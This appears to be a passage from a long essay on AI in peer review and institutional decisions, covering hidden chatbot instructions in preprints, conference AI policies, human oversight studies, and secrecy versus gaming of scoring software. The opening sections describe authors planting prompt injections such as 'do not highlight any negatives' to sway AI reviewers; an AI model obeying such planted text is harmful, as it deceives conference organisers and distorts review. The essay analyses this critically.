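By mid-2025, some authors suspected that chatbots were reading their papers and hid instructions for the chatbots in the text. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found such instructions, including "do not highlight any negatives", in 17 preprints whose lead authors were at 14 institutions in eight countries. A co-author of one preprint, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the instructions as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by using AI.

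The defence would be stronger if the instruction had been designed to expose the reviewer. An instruction to praise the paper gives the organisers no information and benefits only the author. In a July 2025 statement, ICML's *Publication Ethics* accepted hidden instructions meant to detect chatbots but classed those meant to obtain a good review as misconduct. It compared the latter to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. ICLR treats a successful instruction as collusion and holds both the author and the reviewer accountable.

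Secrecy about how much of the reviewing AI did failed to stop authors from gaming it here, because they only had to suspect that a chatbot might review their paper. If AI writes 21% of reviews and these are spread at random, a paper with four reviews has a 61% chance of getting at least one written by AI. The hidden instruction to the chatbot does nothing if all the reviewers are human, so an unscrupulous author loses little by including it unless somebody finds it.

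Secrecy also weakened the defences against hidden instructions. AAAI tested its own system against them before using it, but a reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot probably has no such protection, and cannot report a suspicious result without admitting to using the chatbot. Openness does not fully prevent manipulation. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that superficial rewording of a paper's abstract could raise the scores that AI reviewers gave, with no improvement in the science.

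Organisers who use the same trick to catch reviewers can harm innocent authors. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hid instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer noticed one and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection when he found similar text in a second paper. He also complained that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

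### Who answers for a bad rejection

Suppose three reviewers read a paper and give it 7, 7 and 6 out of 10. A fourth pastes in a chatbot's review and gives it 2. The average falls from 6.7 to 5.5, the area chair rejects the paper, and the authors want to know why.

The rules of both ICLR and ICML make the fourth reviewer responsible for every sentence of the review. But a reviewer who has not read the paper cannot give the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and can only ask the chatbot for one. The organisers can punish the reviewer for breaking a rule, but the authors still don't learn why their paper was rejected.

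The area chair made the decision and can fairly be asked why one low score outweighed three good ones. If the review misdescribed the paper, the area chair should have noticed. If the review was fluent and plausible, the area chair had no particular reason to doubt it, and the fault lies mainly with the reviewer who concealed that a chatbot wrote it. Once organisers know, they are responsible for what happens next. They can discard the review and find another reviewer, as ICML told its area chairs they might have to do. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who received a suspected chatbot review recommending rejection, while the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The reviewer who recommended rejection did not answer follow-up questions, and the editors did not appoint a replacement.

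ICML's penalty raises a separate problem of fairness. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject an offending reviewer's papers "regardless of the merit of the submission", so co-authors who followed every rule could lose a good paper. The threat is effective because reviewers care about their own papers, and it gives co-authors a reason to choose their nominee carefully. But co-authors can't supervise a confidential review, so they are punished for conduct they couldn't check.

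### Whether to permit declared use or ban it

The practical argument for allowing chatbots is that many reviewers will use them anyway, and under a ban they would learn to hide it. In ICML's surveys, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use one to polish their text, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Reviewers working in a second language may have the most to lose. If reviewers disclosed their use, the area chair could also read a review more sceptically when a chatbot had suggested its main criticism. The LessWrong essay *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* proposes five levels of declared use, from correcting grammar to delegating the judgement, but concedes that some reviewers would understate their level.

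AI reviews may also simply be good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared them with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons, with older or different systems, that had opposite results from each other.

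Supporters of a ban first cite confidentiality. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, the rules of a computer-architecture conference, forbid any use because giving an unpublished paper to an outside service may expose it. A conference can largely meet this objection by providing a private tool. A graduate student quoted in Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the student could have asked a chatbot for comments without waiting months for a journal to send them.

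A total ban is also easier to enforce than a partial one. Saha and colleagues found that no detector could reliably separate permitted polishing from forbidden delegation, and ICML could punish only the reviewers who were barred from using chatbots at all. But a total ban is not well enforced either, since more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers admit to breaking it, and it mainly burdens those who obey it.

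The economist Alex Imas, as Emi reports, argues that if chatbots can replace human judgement, conferences should run them directly and stop asking reviewers. If human judgement is still worth having, conferences must penalise reviewers who fake it, because chatbot reviews take so little effort that they will soon crowd out human ones. Either way, there is no good case for secret delegation. A conference can buy an AI review for under a dollar, as AAAI did, so a reviewer who secretly submits one contributes almost nothing and deprives the paper of a human reading. If several reviewers of the same paper use the same model, the area chair may also mistake one opinion for independent agreement.

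This argument still allows reviewers to use a chatbot to help with a judgement they have already formed, provided they declare it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who uses a model to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can compare the original with the final review to see whether the opinion changed along with the wording. A reviewer could have a chatbot write the "original" too, which ICLR forbids but may struggle to detect.

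NeurIPS is gathering better evidence in an experiment with reviewers and authors who have agreed to take part. It randomly assigns each review to one of three conditions: no assistance, open-ended use of a built-in language model, or use of the model with more structured guidance. NeurIPS logs every prompt and response, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The logs could show whether reviewers asked for a verdict before writing their own, but they will not record any use of a separate chatbot.

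## What human reviewers do with a machine's advice, and who takes the blame

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's score sways admissions readers at a highly selective American university. Showing readers false scores would have harmed real applicants, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but often gave the same applicant different scores. They then showed readers the score from one of the two, chosen at random.

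### Two scores for the same applicant

The experiment took place during the 2022 regular admissions round. Standardised test scores had become optional during the pandemic and applications had risen, so the university wanted software to help readers decide where to focus. Two models predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the application form, including grades, courses, essays and activities. One was trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on decisions from the previous two years. Readers saw a score from 1 to 10 alongside the application and did not know which model it came from. The university had no cut-off score.

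The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). Among these, about 4.4% of applicants were admitted when readers saw the higher score and 4.0% when readers saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it would have been much larger if readers had followed whatever score they saw. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the choice of score affected decisions.

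This rules out a large influence but not a moderate one. The margin of error extends to about 1.1 percentage points. With a 4% admission rate, an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The paper's breakdown by size of disagreement is also less reassuring than its discussion suggests. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, 5.3% of applicants were admitted if readers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect of showing the higher score, but the admission rates imply a positive one, and the signs look reversed throughout that half of the table. A recalculation from the admission rates gives applicants whose scores differed by two to six points about a 4.2% chance of admission with the higher score shown and 3.1% with the lower one. Readers may therefore have responded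 to some of the larger differences, although this calculation was made after the fact and the pattern is uneven, since applicants with a gap of five points did worse with the higher score.

The experiment did not measure the effective share, because readers saw a score for every applicant. They may have ignored the scores, or relied on them without treating a 6 very differently from a 7. In the second case, a mistake common to both models could have affected many decisions without showing up in the results. Readers also saw no margin of error or second score, so the experiment does not show whether telling them about a score's uncertainty would change what they do.

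### Biased recommendations in a hiring task

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger influence. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified. Names and memberships of student and cultural societies indicated the candidates' race.

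Participants made their first selection without advice. In the next three rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated: one balanced set, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed them. With only four suitable candidates, anyone who chose three of them had to take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often white candidates got two of the three places. These are the results for the eight better-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner:

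| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The influence was similar for low-paid jobs, though participants went against severely biased advice slightly more often. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were often influenced by them too.

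The 90% is how often the favoured group got the extra place, not the share of recommendations that participants accepted. The candidates were equally good, so a participant in a hurry could reasonably use the advice to break a tie. The harm comes from software that breaks ties the same way for thousands of vacancies. Someone who sees a single shortlist can't distinguish such software from an unbiased system that happened to prefer two white candidates, but the employer can do so by adding up the recommendations.

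The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which suggests that some were not paying much attention. The researchers excluded those rounds and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. However, none of the paper's pairwise comparisons for this effect was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for relying on such training.

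The two experiments differed in more than the participants' expertise, so they don't establish that experts resist software and amateurs follow it. The hiring software recommended particular people, while the admissions readers saw a number that differed between the models by 1.5 points on average. Admissions readers also had real differences between applicants to consider. Testing professional recruiters with both kinds of output would help separate these explanations.

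### When overrides help and when they do harm

Neither experiment could show whether people were right to follow the advice, because the job candidates were equally good and admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer. Bail decisions are easier to check. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies them in a large American city, where judges have to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who miss court or commit new crimes. The judges see a recommendation from software and often override it.

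A strict judge will see less misconduct just by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the software's 80 safest defendants would have included only 14 such people, the judge's overrides led to two more cases of misconduct. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges. This works because the city assigns cases almost at random.

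Judges' overrides of the software increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. In a survey, the 10% who did better than the software gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the software did not consider. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

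Overrides had better results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and others, who found that Black children were more likely than white children to be investigated, but that staff had narrowed the gap to 9%, from the 20% the software alone would have produced. A smaller gap does not prove that individual decisions were more accurate. But De-Arteaga and others found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

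The better judges in the bail study seem to have succeeded by using relevant facts that the software lacked, and the child welfare staff may have done the same. An institution therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they override the software. Reviewers who override it 20% of the time could be adding useful information or noise, and the institution has to follow up the outcomes to find out which.

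### Why the best machine alone can be the wrong partner

In these studies, people saw the software's output before they decided. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) instead consider a person who chooses which cases to hand over to software, which then decides them without review. They prove that the software that performs best alone can work much less well with a person than software designed for the cases people will give it.

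Their paper discusses software that books flights, and a simplified version shows why. Suppose an assistant has to set the highest price worth paying for each trip. The assistant knows whether a trip is for business or pleasure, but cannot tell a quiet week for air travel from a busy one. The software can tell the weeks apart but not the trips. The four combinations are equally common:

| Trip and week | Right price | Assistant | General machine | Machine for personal trips |
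|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, quiet | $200 | $300 | $600 | $200 |
| Personal, busy | $400 | $300 | $700 | $400 |
| Business, quiet | $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 |
| Business, busy | $1,000 | $1,000 | $700 | $400 |

The general machine is the most accurate version of the software when it works alone. In a quiet week it has to set one price for trips worth $200 and trips worth $1,000, so it uses the average. The assistant is off by only $100 on personal trips and exactly right on business trips, so she never hands any over to the software. If the designer ignores business trips, the software prices every personal trip correctly. The assistant then hands over all the personal trips and keeps the business trips, and together they make no mistakes.

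Working alone, this second machine would do worse than the general one, because it would price business trips $600 to $800 too low. The average squared error, which the model uses to give large errors more weight, would double. In Greenwood and colleagues' own example, which has 16 equally likely situations, tailoring the machine reduces the pair's average loss from 54.5 to about 5.3, but would increase the machine's loss from 202 to about 268 if it worked alone.

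An institution that tests software only on its own accuracy could therefore buy the wrong product for a shared process. It could also do damage later by dismissing the staff and giving every case to a machine designed to handle only some cases. A vendor may instead want people to use its software as much as possible, and Greenwood and colleagues show that pursuing this goal can make the person and the software perform far worse together.

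The model assumes that people know from experience whether they or the software do better on each type of case, and delegate accordingly. The bail judges' overrides are a reason to doubt this. Finding the best design is also NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work for every problem. A designer can instead retrain the software repeatedly on the cases that people hand over. In simulations, this method often came close to the best result, but it can get stuck on a poor division of the work.

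### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws and guidelines allow governments to use software for important decisions if a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies require.

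Under the policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are generally supposed to be free to disagree with the software, to understand how it works and to consider all the relevant information. Green finds problems with all three. People who are free to disagree often override good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations can increase their trust in the software even when it is wrong. Reviewers still rely on it too much after training, and even after explicit instructions to check its output. The task is also difficult because institutions often buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to spot its mistakes.

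Green adds that if reviewers can't do this, requiring them makes a faulty system look safe. His main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's judgment on COMPAS, which let judges consider the score as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that must not change any is useless. Austria's job service was similarly inconsistent, praising its software's precision but calling it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

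Green argues that human oversight also shifts responsibility onto the reviewer. The institution takes credit for the software when things go well and blames the reviewer when they don't, although its managers chose the system and decided how staff would use it.

### How far the replies succeed

Green may be too pessimistic about experienced staff. The child welfare workers corrected some of the software's errors, and the admissions readers were not strongly swayed by which score they saw. But Lee and colleagues caution that their result does not show that readers were overseeing the software. Readers who ignored the score would have produced the same result, and the university would then have gained little from the software.

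Better procedures can also help. Reviewers can record a preliminary decision before they see the software's output, as AAAI's reviewers now do. Green cites experiments in which this improved results, and accepts that it is still unclear how much human oversight can improve. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. A reviewer who disagrees with the software still has to work out which answer is right.

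Another reply is that reviewers have purposes besides improving average accuracy. They can listen to an applicant who says the file is wrong, consider circumstances the software leaves out, and give reasons. Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in hiring decisions on similar grounds, even though their participants followed biased advice. This is a good argument for having a reviewer only if the reviewer has time to listen.

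Green does not want to remove people from these decisions either, so the disagreement is mainly about whether having a reviewer should be enough to make a system acceptable. Green argues convincingly that it should not. Even if a reviewer caught every false match from a facial recognition system, it would still be an open question whether the police should use it.

### Justifying the system before use

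Green would instead require the institution to justify the system before using it. For important government decisions, an agency would have to publish its justification in a written report.

The agency would first explain why it should use software in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For other uses, the case for software would be weaker the more individual judgement the decision required and the less evidence there was that the software was reliable. Untrustworthy software would not be allowed in decisions that need a lot of discretion, even if a person reviewed its output.

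The agency would then have to show that people can work well with the software. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who would use it. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, for instance to check whether they differed by race. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before use. Similarly, Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

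UNC's trials compared its essay-scoring program's scores with staff scores. Green's test would also have measured whether evaluators made better decisions when they could see the program's score.

The proposal has drawbacks. Experiments take time, small agencies may lack the staff to run them, and a council could approve a report without understanding it. Laboratory results also may not carry over to real work. For example, someone who had seen only the hiring experiment might have wrongly predicted that admissions readers would follow their scores closely. A limited trial with real cases would provide better evidence but would expose some applicants to an unproven system. Even so, the agency is in a much better position than an individual reviewer to find out whether the software works.

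### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation and harms the person operating it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A filter clogged, the cooling system failed and a relief valve stuck open. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator. They inferred the amount from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters, and the designers had not given the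 operators the reading they needed.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall warning went silent at the most extreme angles and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor fault and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

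The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, and Elish does not deny this. She objects that people described the machines as safer than their operators, then held the operators responsible for rescuing the machines in an emergency. She does not think that people blame the operators after every failure. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software by the time the accidents became widely known.

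Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green therefore holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers.

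Mistakes in admissions or hiring rarely cause a public scandal. An applicant whom a university wrongly rejects may never find out, so often nobody gets the blame. When a mistake is discovered, the reviewer's name is on the decision, but the people who chose the software or set the workload may not appear in the file.

Software can also protect reviewers from blame. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may have felt less exposed to blame if a defendant they released went on to offend, because they could point to the recommendation.

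If reviewers are protected from blame when they follow the software but not when they override it, they have a reason to follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a recommendation is mistaken, and that a wrong override brings 10 points of blame but a wrong acceptance only 2. The expected blame is 4 points for overriding and 1.2 for accepting. The reviewer would have to be more than 83% sure for overriding to be safer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of problem, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it carries a penalty.

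### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

A reviewer deserves blame for missing an error only if they had a fair chance to catch it and act on it. This requires time, information, authority and freedom from any penalty for a reasonable override. An institution that wants to hold a reviewer responsible should be able to show all four:

| What the reviewer needs | What the institution should be able to show |
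|---|---|
| Time | The workload allowed the reviewer to read the whole file |
| Information | The reviewer could see the relevant facts and knew what the software leaves out and where it tends to fail |
| Authority | The reviewer could make a different decision and have it carried out |
| No penalty for an override | Overriding took no more work than accepting, and a reasonable override that went wrong would have counted no more heavily than a wrong acceptance |

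A reviewer's time is the easiest thing to check. A reviewer with 120 files and an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, the reviewer has time to do that for only 40 files. Whoever set the workload is mainly responsible for a mistake in one of the other 80, unless the reviewer hid the problem by certifying that they had read everything.

Reviewers can fairly be blamed for an error only if they have information relevant to it. A recruiter can fairly take the blame for missing a qualification that is plainly on a CV. But the recruiter cannot see from one shortlist that the software favours white candidates across the company, so responsibility for that pattern lies with the managers and developers who can examine the company-wide results. Aylin Caliskan, the hiring study's senior author, told the University of Washington that she did not want to place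 all the responsibility on the people using AI.

Reviewers with formal authority to overrule a machine may lack the means to act on their own judgment. An Austrian adviser who disagreed with a job seeker's classification, for example, would have needed a training place to offer. Disagreeing may also bring extra work that isn't set out in any rule. The Home Office's screen prompts officials for an explanation only if they reject a recommendation.

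But if most judges' overrides make decisions worse, as the bail study suggests, an institution has good reason to discourage careless ones, and asking reviewers to explain their overrides is a mild way to do so. It could also ask them to explain acceptances, which would remove the advantage of agreeing. It could judge reviewers on their results over many cases rather than punish a single override that turned out badly. A reviewer whose overrides did no better than chance might then need training or a narrower role without deserving blame.

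The institution remains responsible for choosing the software even when a reviewer meets all four conditions. But some reviewers have little claim to be in a moral crumple zone. A scientist who secretly submits a chatbot's review of a paper, for example, chose to use the machine and could have read the paper or declined to review it.

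## When secrecy is justified: gaming, trade secrets and loss of trust

Institutions that keep their software secret usually give one of two reasons. Public bodies such as the Home Office argue that people would game the software if they knew how it worked, and companies argue that rivals would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that either reason can be valid, but they do not think the institution should decide whether it is.

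In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has different interests and knows more about the work. Cofone and Strandburg treat institutions that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. An institution that publishes its error rates risks criticism and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of openness, perhaps without realising it. Cofone and Strandburg would let others rebut an institution's claim that it needs secrecy.

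### Disclosure in stages

Under their proposal, an institution would start by publishing how often its software wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people, with separate figures for different social groups. Suppose the software assesses 10,000 applicants and is wrong about 3% of the 7,800 in one group and 35% of the 2,200 in another. It makes 234 mistakes in the larger group and 770 in the smaller one. The overall error rate is about 10%, which might seem tolerable to someone who saw only that figure.

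Nobody can raise a score or copy a product by reading the software's error rates. If the rates look bad, the institution must justify them, and if it can't, it must disclose more. It might describe the training data or release its code with the sensitive parts removed, and it could show the most sensitive details only to a regulator. Policymakers could stop an institution from using software whose error rates it doesn't know.

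It is hard to know which decisions were wrong. A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid theirs. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors by reviewing a sample of cases more closely. Institutions would also publish how outcomes differ between groups. These differences are easy to measure but do not prove that any decision was wrong.

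### The gaming argument, premise by premise

The argument that openness leads to gaming has four premises:

1. If the institution publishes a fact about its software, people learn what the software measures.
2. They can change what it measures cheaply.
3. The change does not reflect real merit.
4. The harm exceeds the value of openness.

An institution needs all four to be true of the particular fact it wants to withhold.

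Publishing software's formula shows people what it measures, but publishing its error rates or the number of files that staff read does not. Secrecy also does not stop people from guessing, as some authors showed when they hid instructions for chatbots in their papers. But with a complex model, even someone who knows every input may not be able to tell which changes would help.

Some measurements are much harder for applicants to change than others, and some, such as age or criminal record, are impossible to change. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If its software checks for a single 10-hour stint of volunteering, almost anyone can qualify within a couple of days. If it checks for 10 hours a week over five years, an applicant needs about 2,600 hours, and few people would do that just to get the job. The stricter measure is harder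 to game and also better at finding devoted people, so Cofone and Strandburg think institutions can usually publish accurate measures safely.

Many responses to a published formula are not gaming. An applicant who learns that a job requires a certain computer program, and takes a course in it, becomes a better candidate. Other applicants change their applications to make up for the software's mistakes. Amazon once developed a CV-screening tool that put women at a disadvantage. A woman who removed signs of her sex from her CV would have been assessed more fairly, so preventing such changes does not justify secrecy.

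Some real gaming may also be worth tolerating. Suppose that publishing a formula lets 20 unqualified applicants through, but also lets 50 qualified applicants avoid a mistake that would have excluded them. The institution makes 30 fewer errors. It may still prefer secrecy, because publishing would leave it to deal with the 20 unqualified recruits, while under secrecy it would never hear from the 50 qualified applicants it rejected.

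### Tax audits, the strongest case

The US Internal Revenue Service uses software to give tax returns a "DIF score", which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Staff then screen the highest-scoring returns and choose which ones to audit. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 6103*, no law requires the government to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax assessment, collection or enforcement.

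Congress added this protection in 1981, in the middle of a legal dispute over government data tapes. An appeals court had upheld an order to release the tapes and the Supreme Court had put the release on hold, according to the later judgment in *Long v. U.S.*

The gaming argument works well for tax fraud detection. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) imagines tax evaders looking for warning signs such as high charitable donations. The real standards are secret, so suppose that the software flags donations above $7,000, and that 1,000 people claim donations they never made. Of these, 400 claim $9,000 and 600 claim $2,000, for a total of $4.8 million. If the IRS published the limit, all 1,000 could claim $6,900, which would raise the false claims to $6.9 million, and the software would flag none of them. Taxpayers can easily type a different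 number, and doing so does not make them any more honest. The 400 who had claimed $9,000 would claim less than before, but the increase from the other 600 would more than offset this.

Openness is also less valuable here than in hiring or admissions. Tax law is public, so honest taxpayers can work out what they owe without knowing how the IRS picks returns to audit. A high score leads at most to an audit. Taxpayers can produce their records during the audit and appeal the result, whereas a rejected job applicant usually gets no hearing. An unnecessary audit still takes up their time, and they may have to pay an accountant.

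Tax audits also expose a weakness in the view that accurate measures are hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg make an exception for measures that people can easily make inaccurate. For example, police may identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout, but only until the gang finds out and meets somewhere else. Similarly, large donations may be a good sign of tax fraud only until cheats learn that the IRS is looking for them. A secret formula's error rates therefore do not show how well it would work if it were public.

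The IRS also keeps the DIF scores of individual returns secret, and they fall under the same protection, according to an IRS lawyer's advice published in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019). Individual scores can reveal a formula. If the formula were a weighted sum of 20 items plus a constant, anyone with 21 sufficiently varied returns and their scores could calculate every weight.

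### Whether tax secrecy covers the delegated share

The reasons for hiding the tax formula do not apply to how the IRS divides the work between software and staff. For example, the number of high-scoring returns that staff decide not to audit is not a standard for selecting returns, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Publishing that number would not help tax cheats much either, because the IRS already publishes the proportion of returns it audits, which is closer to what they would want to know.

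Taxpayers now have more reason to ask about the human part of the decision. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its headcount has hardly changed since, despite over 4,000 new hires. In November 2026, an IRS official described a pilot of an AI agent that would work on possible fraud cases after other software has flagged and sorted the returns. According to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), the agent would assemble the case and a person would decide. If fewer staff have to check more cases, their part in the decision could shrink without any change to the formula, and taxpayers would not know.

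Official investigators have shown that some openness is possible even here, by publishing findings and recommendations about the IRS's selection models without revealing how to avoid an audit. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the models had led to a high percentage of audits that did not change the tax due, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the AI models.

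The finding does not prove that the models are bad. Suppose an audit would change the tax on 10% of randomly chosen returns but on 50% of those the software picks. Half of the audits would find nothing, but each would still be five times as likely to change the tax as an audit of a random return. To judge the models, the public would need both percentages, and the IRS could publish them without revealing its standards.

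### When publishing the share deters gaming

Whether an institution can safely publish the share of decisions it delegates to software depends partly on how large that share is. Suppose gaming the system takes an applicant money or effort worth 30, and succeeding is worth 100. Gaming works only if software reads the file, because a person would see through it. If the chance that software reads the file is *p*, the average gain is 100*p* − 30, so gaming is worthwhile when *p* is above 30%.

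| Published chance that software reads the file | Average return from gaming | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | +30 |

Publishing the software's share of a decision deters gaming if the share is 10% but encourages it if the share is 60%. Applicants who see the 60% figure learn that a trick would be worth finding, but they still have to find one that works, and the figure doesn't show what the software measures.

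Applicants can also draw conclusions from a university's silence. Suppose five universities use software to read 10%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 90% of their files, and none of them publishes its share. Applicants who know only the average, 45%, have reason to game all five. The universities at 10% and 25% can prevent this by publishing their shares. Applicants can then infer that the other three are probably above 30%, since any university below that would benefit from publishing.

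The process can go further if gaming costs some applicants more than others. The three silent universities have an average share of about 63%, so even applicants with a cost of 50 will try to game them. The university at 40% can deter those applicants by publishing. The two universities that remain silent then average 75%, which is high enough to tempt applicants with a cost of 70. The university at 60% can deter them by publishing too. Only the university at 90% has nothing to gain from disclosure, so applicants can infer its share from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

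Unravelling requires that applicants can believe what universities publish. If nobody can check the figures, the university at 60% can also announce 10%. Applicants then have no reason to believe any announcement, so the honest university at 10% gains nothing by making one, and silence no longer suggests a large share.

Most institutions decide for themselves how to describe the role of software in their decisions. Employers in New York judge how much their software counts, and French university programmes choose how to describe their use of algorithms. Silence can also be innocent, since many institutions have never measured how much their software contributes. An outside auditor could restore the pressure to disclose by checking the published figure against a sample of records.

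A university where software reads a large share of the files can also defend against gaming better by having people reread some of them than by keeping the share secret. If people reread a random half of the files that software has read, gaming at the university with a 60% share works only 30% of the time, and the applicant breaks even. The university could then publish both the share and its practice of rereading. But rereading takes staff time, which the university may have bought the software to save.

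### Trade secrets

The trade secret argument is that companies will be less willing to invest in developing a product if rivals can copy it immediately, because they may not recover their costs. Cofone and Strandburg find this most convincing for accurate software that a company sells on the open market. When a public body builds its own software or pays for a custom design, the public has already covered the cost. If software is inaccurate, there is little worth protecting, and disclosure might help a competitor make something better.

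They also argue that the usual limits on trade secrets work poorly for software that makes decisions. Rivals are normally free to buy a product and take it apart to see how it works, or to invent the same thing themselves. But a rival cannot buy a lender's refusals and study them, and often lacks the data the lender used to build the model. The secret can therefore last much longer than the original investment justifies. A patent may be an alternative for some parts of the software, because it gives the inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention.

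The vendor's investment does not justify hiding the share of a decision delegated to its software, because that share depends on how the customer uses the software. Measurement Incorporated may have a legitimate interest in keeping secret how its program scores essays. But if UNC published how often its evaluators override the score, rivals would learn almost nothing about how the program works. They might learn that the evaluators do not trust it, which could reduce the company's sales, but protecting a product from a bad reputation does not encourage innovation.

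Even when the formula is a genuine trade secret, the company can show it to a judge or regulator in private, as the European Court of Justice required in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*.

### The fear of losing trust

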